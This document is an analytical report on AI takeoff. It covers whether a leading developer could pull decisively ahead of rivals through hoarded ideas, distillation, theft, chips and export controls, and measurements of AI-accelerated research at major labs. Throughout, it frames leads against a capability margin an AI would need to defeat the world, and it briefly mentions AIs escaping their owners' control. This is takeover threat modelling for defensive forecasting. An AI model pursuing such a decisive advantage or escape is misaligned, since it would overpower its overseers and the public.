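A compute limit doesn't guarantee safety, however. The earlier illustration assumed a four-month lead and a *W* of 24 months. If software provides half of AI progress and compute keeps growing as usual, Epoch's ceiling of about six times for software limits overall progress to about 3.3 times its ordinary speed. The lead then equals 13 months of ordinary progress, which is too little to win. But the defenders run out of time once progress exceeds 2.7 times its ordinary speed, and 13 months would be enough against an unprepared world, where the required margin was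 12 months. With a ceiling of 32 times, the same lead could equal as much as 66 months.

If software mainly determines how fast AI improves, the margin can grow this large within months with no increase in chips. Governments that track chips to monitor AI would see nothing unusual. Rivals with plenty of chips would still fall behind unless they could discover or copy the leader's new algorithms almost as quickly as the leader's AIs produced them.

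## Models of whether a leading developer pulls away from its rivals

In the 30-day example, each developer relied only on its own AIs. Real developers also read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train on one another's outputs. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that one developer could still get decisively ahead. He later found a mistake in his argument that concerns this kind of sharing.

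### Hoarded and shared ideas

Kokotajlo estimated that a 30-year lead would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution, which is equivalent to a lead of 0.3 to 3 years if AI progress is 10 to 100 times as fast. At that pace, he thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over.

People often told him that the winner would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which each project discovers ideas, publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of nine rivals has hoarded 50. The rivals have 450 secret ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100.

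If the nine rivals pooled their secrets, they would have up to 1,450 ideas and overtake the leader. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, but that reason would no longer apply once AIs do the research.

He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive, with the first a year ahead of the second until leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years.

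In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead counted in ideas with a lead in calendar time. He compared projects that hoard all their ideas to two accelerating cars, which, like the pair described earlier, get further apart in distance but not in seconds. If 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, representing public discoveries, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

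An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. The leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100. In the first case, both hoard all their ideas and double their stock each year. In the second, the follower has only public ideas, which start at 100 and double each year. The leader has the same public ideas plus a hoard that starts at 100 and gains one idea for every nine new public ones.

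| Year | All hoarded: gap in ideas | All hoarded: lead in months | Mostly public: gap in ideas | Mostly public: lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 | 200 | 12 | 111 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 12 | 133 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 800 | 12 | 178 | 3.5 |

Faster progress would not help the leader in the second case. If public progress became ten times as fast after year 3, the follower would close the gap in about 11 days instead of 3.5 months, and the capability margin would still equal only 3.5 months of ordinary progress. The earlier illustrations, in which a four-month lead became decisive once progress was fast enough, assumed that each developer drives its own progress.

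According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect the winner of the AI race to dominate think that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time". The same distinction limits this claim. The gap in the number of ideas grows in both cases, but in the second case the leader goes from having twice as many ideas as the follower to having 22 per cent more.

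Kokotajlo concluded that his argument now supported almost the opposite view, that the more widely research is spread, the harder it is for one project to become dominant. He still thought that one corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for it to dominate. In the toy run, a leader that makes 30 per cent of all discoveries and hoards them ends up with about 43 per cent more ideas than the follower, a lead of roughly six months. If it makes 10 per cent, it ends up with 11 per cent more, a lead of less than two months. A 43 per cent advantage is lasting, but it doesn't look decisive unless the secret ideas are the ones that matter most in a conflict.

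As the section on history described, Christiano accepted that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. One reason for treating them differently is that a state can fund a secret project with taxes, while a company that refuses to sell its inventions may fall behind rivals that sell theirs and reinvest the proceeds.

### How quickly rivals can copy

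Kokotajlo's best remaining argument is that copying may not speed up along with research. He and Davidson debated this in the comments under Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. Kokotajlo expected that if China made progress at 100 times the normal speed and sold an impressive new product, American engineers would need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that copying is easier than inventing, because the product provides clues, and that AI should speed up both.

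Kokotajlo had been imagining a follower with only human engineers, while Davidson had been imagining one with very capable AIs of its own. They then considered a follower whose AIs are six months behind the leader's in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo helped write. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage would be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He agreed that the follower might well copy too slowly to catch up.

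Secrecy becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, but mainly against rivals that are already well behind. A rival whose AIs are nearly as good as the leader's could copy almost as fast as the leader invents, which would help it keep up. The size of the lead at the start of the speedup therefore matters a lot.

Lyall's *State of AI in 2026* reports that the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka think new ideas spread quickly between companies, and that computing power, budgets and organisation separate the winners from the rest. At present, ideas spread mainly through people. Researchers who change employers shorten the leader's lead, but changing jobs often takes months, so this would hardly matter if major advances took only weeks.

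Theft can help a rival catch up faster. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese government has probably already broken in. A rival that steals the leader's best model, and has as many chips to run it on, is behind only by the time it took to steal the model and start using it. If that takes one month, and progress is ten times as fast as usual, the rival is still ten months of ordinary progress behind. At that speed, theft keeps a rival close only if it can steal each new model within days.

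Followers can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it, by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In some exchanges, Claude was asked to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces training data for reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

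That is quick enough to matter even if new models arrive every few weeks, although the follower still has to train on the data it collects. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in making distillation look important. Its figures measure how much data the companies gathered but not how much that data improved their models.

A follower might even overtake the leader by using the leader's own product. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without paying to develop the earlier models. Whitfill doubts that OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

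The simplest defence is to keep the best model off the market. People who replied to Whitfill expected companies to keep their strongest systems for their own research and release weaker or narrower ones, or to limit outsiders' access. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors can't train on it. According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI step change model release date*, OpenAI has unreleased models well ahead of Astra, its public one. One of them scored 0.875 on the BenchCAD 2.0 test, compared with Astra's 0.594.

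A leading developer lengthens its lead by using new models internally before releasing them, and the effect would be especially large if major advances took only weeks. A follower can distil only what the leader releases, so if the leader held back each model for two months while progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, the follower would be learning from a system 20 months of ordinary progress out of date.

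### Chips, money and export controls

A large enough share of the world's compute can overcome a head start. While arguing that even a small country could outgrow the world, Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in AI but with only 5 per cent of the world's compute, and the United States with more than ten times as much. He immediately withdrew the example because he thought the United States would catch up fairly quickly. Unlike staff movement, a compute advantage would still work if progress took only weeks, because the chips are already installed. The advantage belongs to whoever owns the chips, who may be the leader. How much it matters depends on the compute bottlenecks described in the previous section.

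Revenue takes longer to have an effect. Selling AI brings in money for more chips, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. During a speedup lasting weeks, developers could only buy or rent chips that already exist. The leader may attract most of the money, since its demonstrations would be the most impressive.

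The need for revenue is also a weak check on secrecy. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. Cunningham and colleagues find that investors' expectations, more than current revenue, still largely finance AI companies. A company that expected to be decisively ahead within months would need its investors to be patient only until then.

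Export controls lengthen the lead of the country that imposes them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the American government and AI companies are restricting Chinese developers' access to chips and model outputs. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), these measures have delayed major releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

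Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. On average, a company's newest model is half an interval old, so going from six months to twelve adds about three months to its average lag behind the leader, even if each new model is as close to the leader at release as before.

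Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut these chip controls, because developers with few chips can learn from American models. Anthropic answers that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. In a speedup lasting weeks, controls already in force would keep working, and a government could cut off rented computing power abroad almost immediately, but a new ban on sales would not affect chips that a rival already owned.

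### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead in AI could also become an economic lead. In Forethought's growth model, because countries trade, a single country could outgrow the rest only if it already had more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

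But no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy was about to start doubling every few weeks might accept that loss in return for dominance.

Copying would remain the main obstacle, partly because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If American AIs told German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, the German government could tax the profits and local firms could study the robots.

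Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it could perhaps gain by automating its research before anyone else and then buying up most of the chips. It would then have to build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion worth in the rest of the world. If it had acquired $1 trillion of capital nine months before a rival caught up, that capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

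Davidson thought physical capital would more likely double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that capital might double much faster if a software-driven speedup came first. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it grew.

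In their debate, Kokotajlo expected growth in software and in industry to overlap, so that a country six months ahead would have most of the world's useful industry before its rivals' AIs caught up. Davidson thought software progress might reach its limits first, in which case followers would get nearly equal AI while the leader was still building factories. He also thought existing firms could bargain. For example, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company or lure away its suppliers.

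Nobody knows how fast AI could make factories multiply, and the economic route depends more on that speed than on the developer's lead. A software speedup that lasted months could still give one developer a decisive advantage in cyberattacks or weapons design long before it owned half the world's machines.

Research on earlier innovation races offers no general rule. *Is AI like disk drives?* notes that some studies find that winning one patent race leads to further innovation, while others find that laggards often innovate more. Sytsma therefore simulated many possibilities, using a leading and a following bloc of countries. In simplified form, with *x* for the gap in AI quality and *z* for the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, the core of the model is

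d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bz*

d*z*/d*t* = *cx* + *ez*

If *a* is positive, a gap in quality widens by itself, as in a software-driven speedup. If *a* and *e* are both negative, each gap would shrink by itself, but together they still grow if *bc* is greater than *ae*. Suppose both gaps would shrink by 20 per cent a year, so *ae* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.9, *bc* is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, because wider use improves its AI and better AI brings wider use. If both are 0.1, *bc* is 0.01 and the follower catches up. The full model adds hardware shortages and the reinvestment of income in more hardware.

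The table gives the results after 20 years, in per cent of runs. The ranges cover fast and slow investment.

| Leader's head start | Gap fades | Income gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24 | 34–38 | 39–46 |
| 6 months | 20–22 | 27–33 | 45–53 |
| 12 months | 20–21 | 23–34 | 46–57 |
| 24 months | 20–22 | 16–21 | 58–62 |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap faded. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so by assumption the quality gap was self-widening in about 62 per cent of runs. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The top of the range represents a case in which only the leader automates AI research and a quarter of the resulting software speedup never reaches the follower.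 If followers copied more, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model, *a* would be smaller or negative.

Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then tries to restrict the leader's technology, hardware and supply chains. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold income gap, the strongest version of this policy prevented that outcome in 93 per cent of runs without a self-widening quality gap, but in only 12 per cent of runs with one. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. Even with a self-widening quality gap, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich, so rivals would see its economic dominance coming long before it was complete. The model leaves out war, alliances and AIs that escape their owners' control.

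## Measurements of how fast AI is speeding up AI research

How far a leader can pull away depends on *r*, the number of months of ordinary progress it makes per calendar month. In October and November 2026, figures from inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI let outsiders estimate *r* for real companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it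 free use of AI for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

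Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is wider. An index built from easy and hard tests has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

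When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Even a precise index would cover only one company's results on tasks with clear answers. It can't show how fast rivals are improving, or whether Anthropic's models are improving equally fast at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next. It also can't show the size of *W*, the margin an AI would need to defeat everyone else. The models already do very well on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less and less room to measure further gains.

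METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

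Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is directly relevant to whether a software-driven speedup could continue, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

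### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be helping researchers by a factor of about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation divides AI progress into two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. AI has sped up only algorithmic progress. Suppose each source used to supply one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute used to supply only a third of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

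Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²).

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to make up a growing difference. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary gain has reached about ten.

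Cotra compares this speedup to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. It differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for the range METR thought plausible, assuming that compute previously supplied between a third and a half of progress.

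| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5–1.6× | 2–3× |
| 2× | 2.5–3× | 6–9× |
| 3× | 4–5× | 16–25× |

If labour has a weight of only a third, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the labour required rises with the cube of the pace instead of the square. Cotra's pace of two to three times would then require 8 to 27 times as much labour.

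Anthropic staff said internal models made them about 12 times faster at their work, which Cotra saw as support for the estimate. But that figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Research may also speed up by less than individual tasks do, because someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

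If the estimate is roughly right, ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress, so limited compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are already offsetting most of the benefit, as the economic models predict. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound rapidly, because better models will speed up the researchers even more.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Scores on its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

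A month later, however, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October report is better evidence about pace because it describes a measured trend. But AI could have been contributing a lot even then, if its help only made up for ideas getting harder to find.

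The 88 per cent figure doesn't conflict with METR's findings either. At Anthropic, too, AI mostly helps people do research. People can steer nearly every change to a program and still finish several times as many changes in a week.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of measurement on 22 November. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" 40 per cent, the loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity,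 is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this number is the key to understanding progress in AI, because later training mostly harnesses what a model learned in pretraining. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. The differences look small, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

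METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

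AI may not have caused the steep fall. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If two years of ordinary progress reach the models within six months, progress looks four times as fast even though nobody has worked any faster. If this explanation is right, the fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

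The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens.

### Why the figures differ

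Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with the difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's products improved greatly.

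Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss can speed up at different times without being inconsistent. In 2026, OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend while two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better than another may still gain less from writing out a long answer.

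Comparing the companies' losses directly would be misleading because Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model gives a word a 40 per cent chance, its loss is 0.92 when the word is one token, but averages 0.46 per token when the word is two. The trend within each company is more informative. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, as shown by the curve it published in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

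The companies may also have adopted the same improvement at different times, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

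Epoch AI also dates a speedup of about 90 per cent across the whole industry to April 2024. But the gains depended on the kind of task. In another analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That setting had not been a focus of reinforcement learning. An AI might similarly improve very quickly at graded tasks but more slowly at the unfamiliar ones that a takeover would involve.

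METR also thinks that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, so its view of how the speedup began is similar to nostalgebraist's. They disagree about what is sustaining it now. The public data can't show who is right, because a lasting improvement in training methods and growing help from AI would both make the index rise faster. METR had more information, but its reasons are redacted.

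### Jumps and rivals

Anthropic's acceleration may not have been smooth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family larger than its earlier Opus models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

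The earlier illustration assumed a four-month lead and a *W* of 24 months. Under those assumptions, a leader moving at twice the ordinary pace could jump ahead by almost 16 months of ordinary progress and still be unable to win. But the defenders would run out of time if the leader moved at 2.7 times the ordinary pace, which is within the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic.

These figures assume that the follower speeds up too. If the follower stays at the ordinary pace while the leader doubles its own, the gap grows by one month of ordinary progress every month. A 4-month gap would grow to 16 months after a year and to 24 after 20 months, even if the leader sped up no further.

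The cause of Anthropic's speedup therefore matters for the second premise, that several developers stay close to the leader. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI found a better way to train models, moved ahead, and lost its advantage when Anthropic made a similar change about a year later. The premise relies on this kind of catching up. If AI is now the main cause, the company with the best internal model benefits most and can refuse to share that model. Google DeepMind's steady index in October is some evidence that the speedup had not reached every leading developer.

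### Secrecy and warning

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

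Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

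Outsiders waited about three months for a fuller account of the August estimate. In the illustration, a three-month delay in news of a threat would cut the warning at double speed from 12 months to 9, exactly as long as the defenders need. Some information came out sooner, in September, when Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model put the speedup at 1.5 or more. But Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If specialists underestimated the speedup by that much, hospitals and power companies probably haven't planned for anything faster.

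Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Publishing them might help rivals keep up with the leader, but it would also speed up the whole industry and leave defenders less time.

Publishing the pace of progress reveals much less than publishing the methods behind it. OpenAI published its loss figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, they show competitors more clearly how far along it is. A competitor who learns that loss is falling seven times as fast still has to work out how OpenAI did it, while a defender can immediately use the number to decide how soon protections must be ready.

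## Measurements of the gap between the leading model and its followers

METR's estimate concerns *r*, the pace of progress, but the capability margin depends just as much on *L*, the lead. Researchers usually estimate the lead by taking a follower's score on some test and counting the days between when a leading model first reached that score and when the follower did.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. The best of them on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024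 came out roughly two to six months behind.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI evens this out by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on its Epoch Capabilities Index and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months.

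That figure makes the followers look closer to the leader, because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average rises to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes almost seven months to gain 8 points.

### How long catching up takes

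Strictly, a lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Raschka's chart, 368. Nobody knows yet how long Moonshot will take to get from 337 to 368. That time will equal the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader was at 337, only if Moonshot repeats the leader's progress at the same pace.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026) estimated that American models had reached Kimi K3's level on Epoch's index 4.4 to 5.3 months before Moonshot announced it in July. The paper also projected when Chinese models would match the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. If Moonshot's past trend continued, its models would reach that score in late December, 8.6 months after the launch. The trend for China's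 leading models as a whole put the match 11 months after the launch.

Moonshot seems to have caught up faster on Artificial Analysis's index. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out almost seven months after Mythos Preview launched. Epoch's index may be a harder test. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 on that index, about Fable 5's level, by March 2027.

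### Why the benchmarks disagree

Kimi K3 was about five months behind the leading model on Epoch's index but less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where agent work and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the weight.

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, varied even more. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results from April 2026, it matched American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag of eight months.

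CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, and some of the tasks were not public. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent in one mathematics contest. In a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and a test on which every strong model scores close to 100 per cent cannot show differences in their ability.

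To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a points scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 7 per cent of the time. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in capability.

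Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that any fixed set of benchmarks is misleading. People design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, and it stops being informative once developers have improved their models until nearly all of them do well on it. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. At the start of each era, one company makes an advance that puts it ahead, and the others then work out what it did. The time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

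Three eras provide only two such halvings, and the team chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. The first closed model of an era is also easier to match than the latest one. If the leader keeps improving, a follower can match that first model sooner in each era without getting closer to the leader.

### Gaps among companies and countries

Epoch's data from the end of May 2026 include these models from seven companies. The last column converts each gap from points to months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

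| Company | Model | Score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150 | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150 | 8 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order of the four American companies means little. The order also changes quickly. By July, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis's index. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called Google's new Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement, but still overrated.

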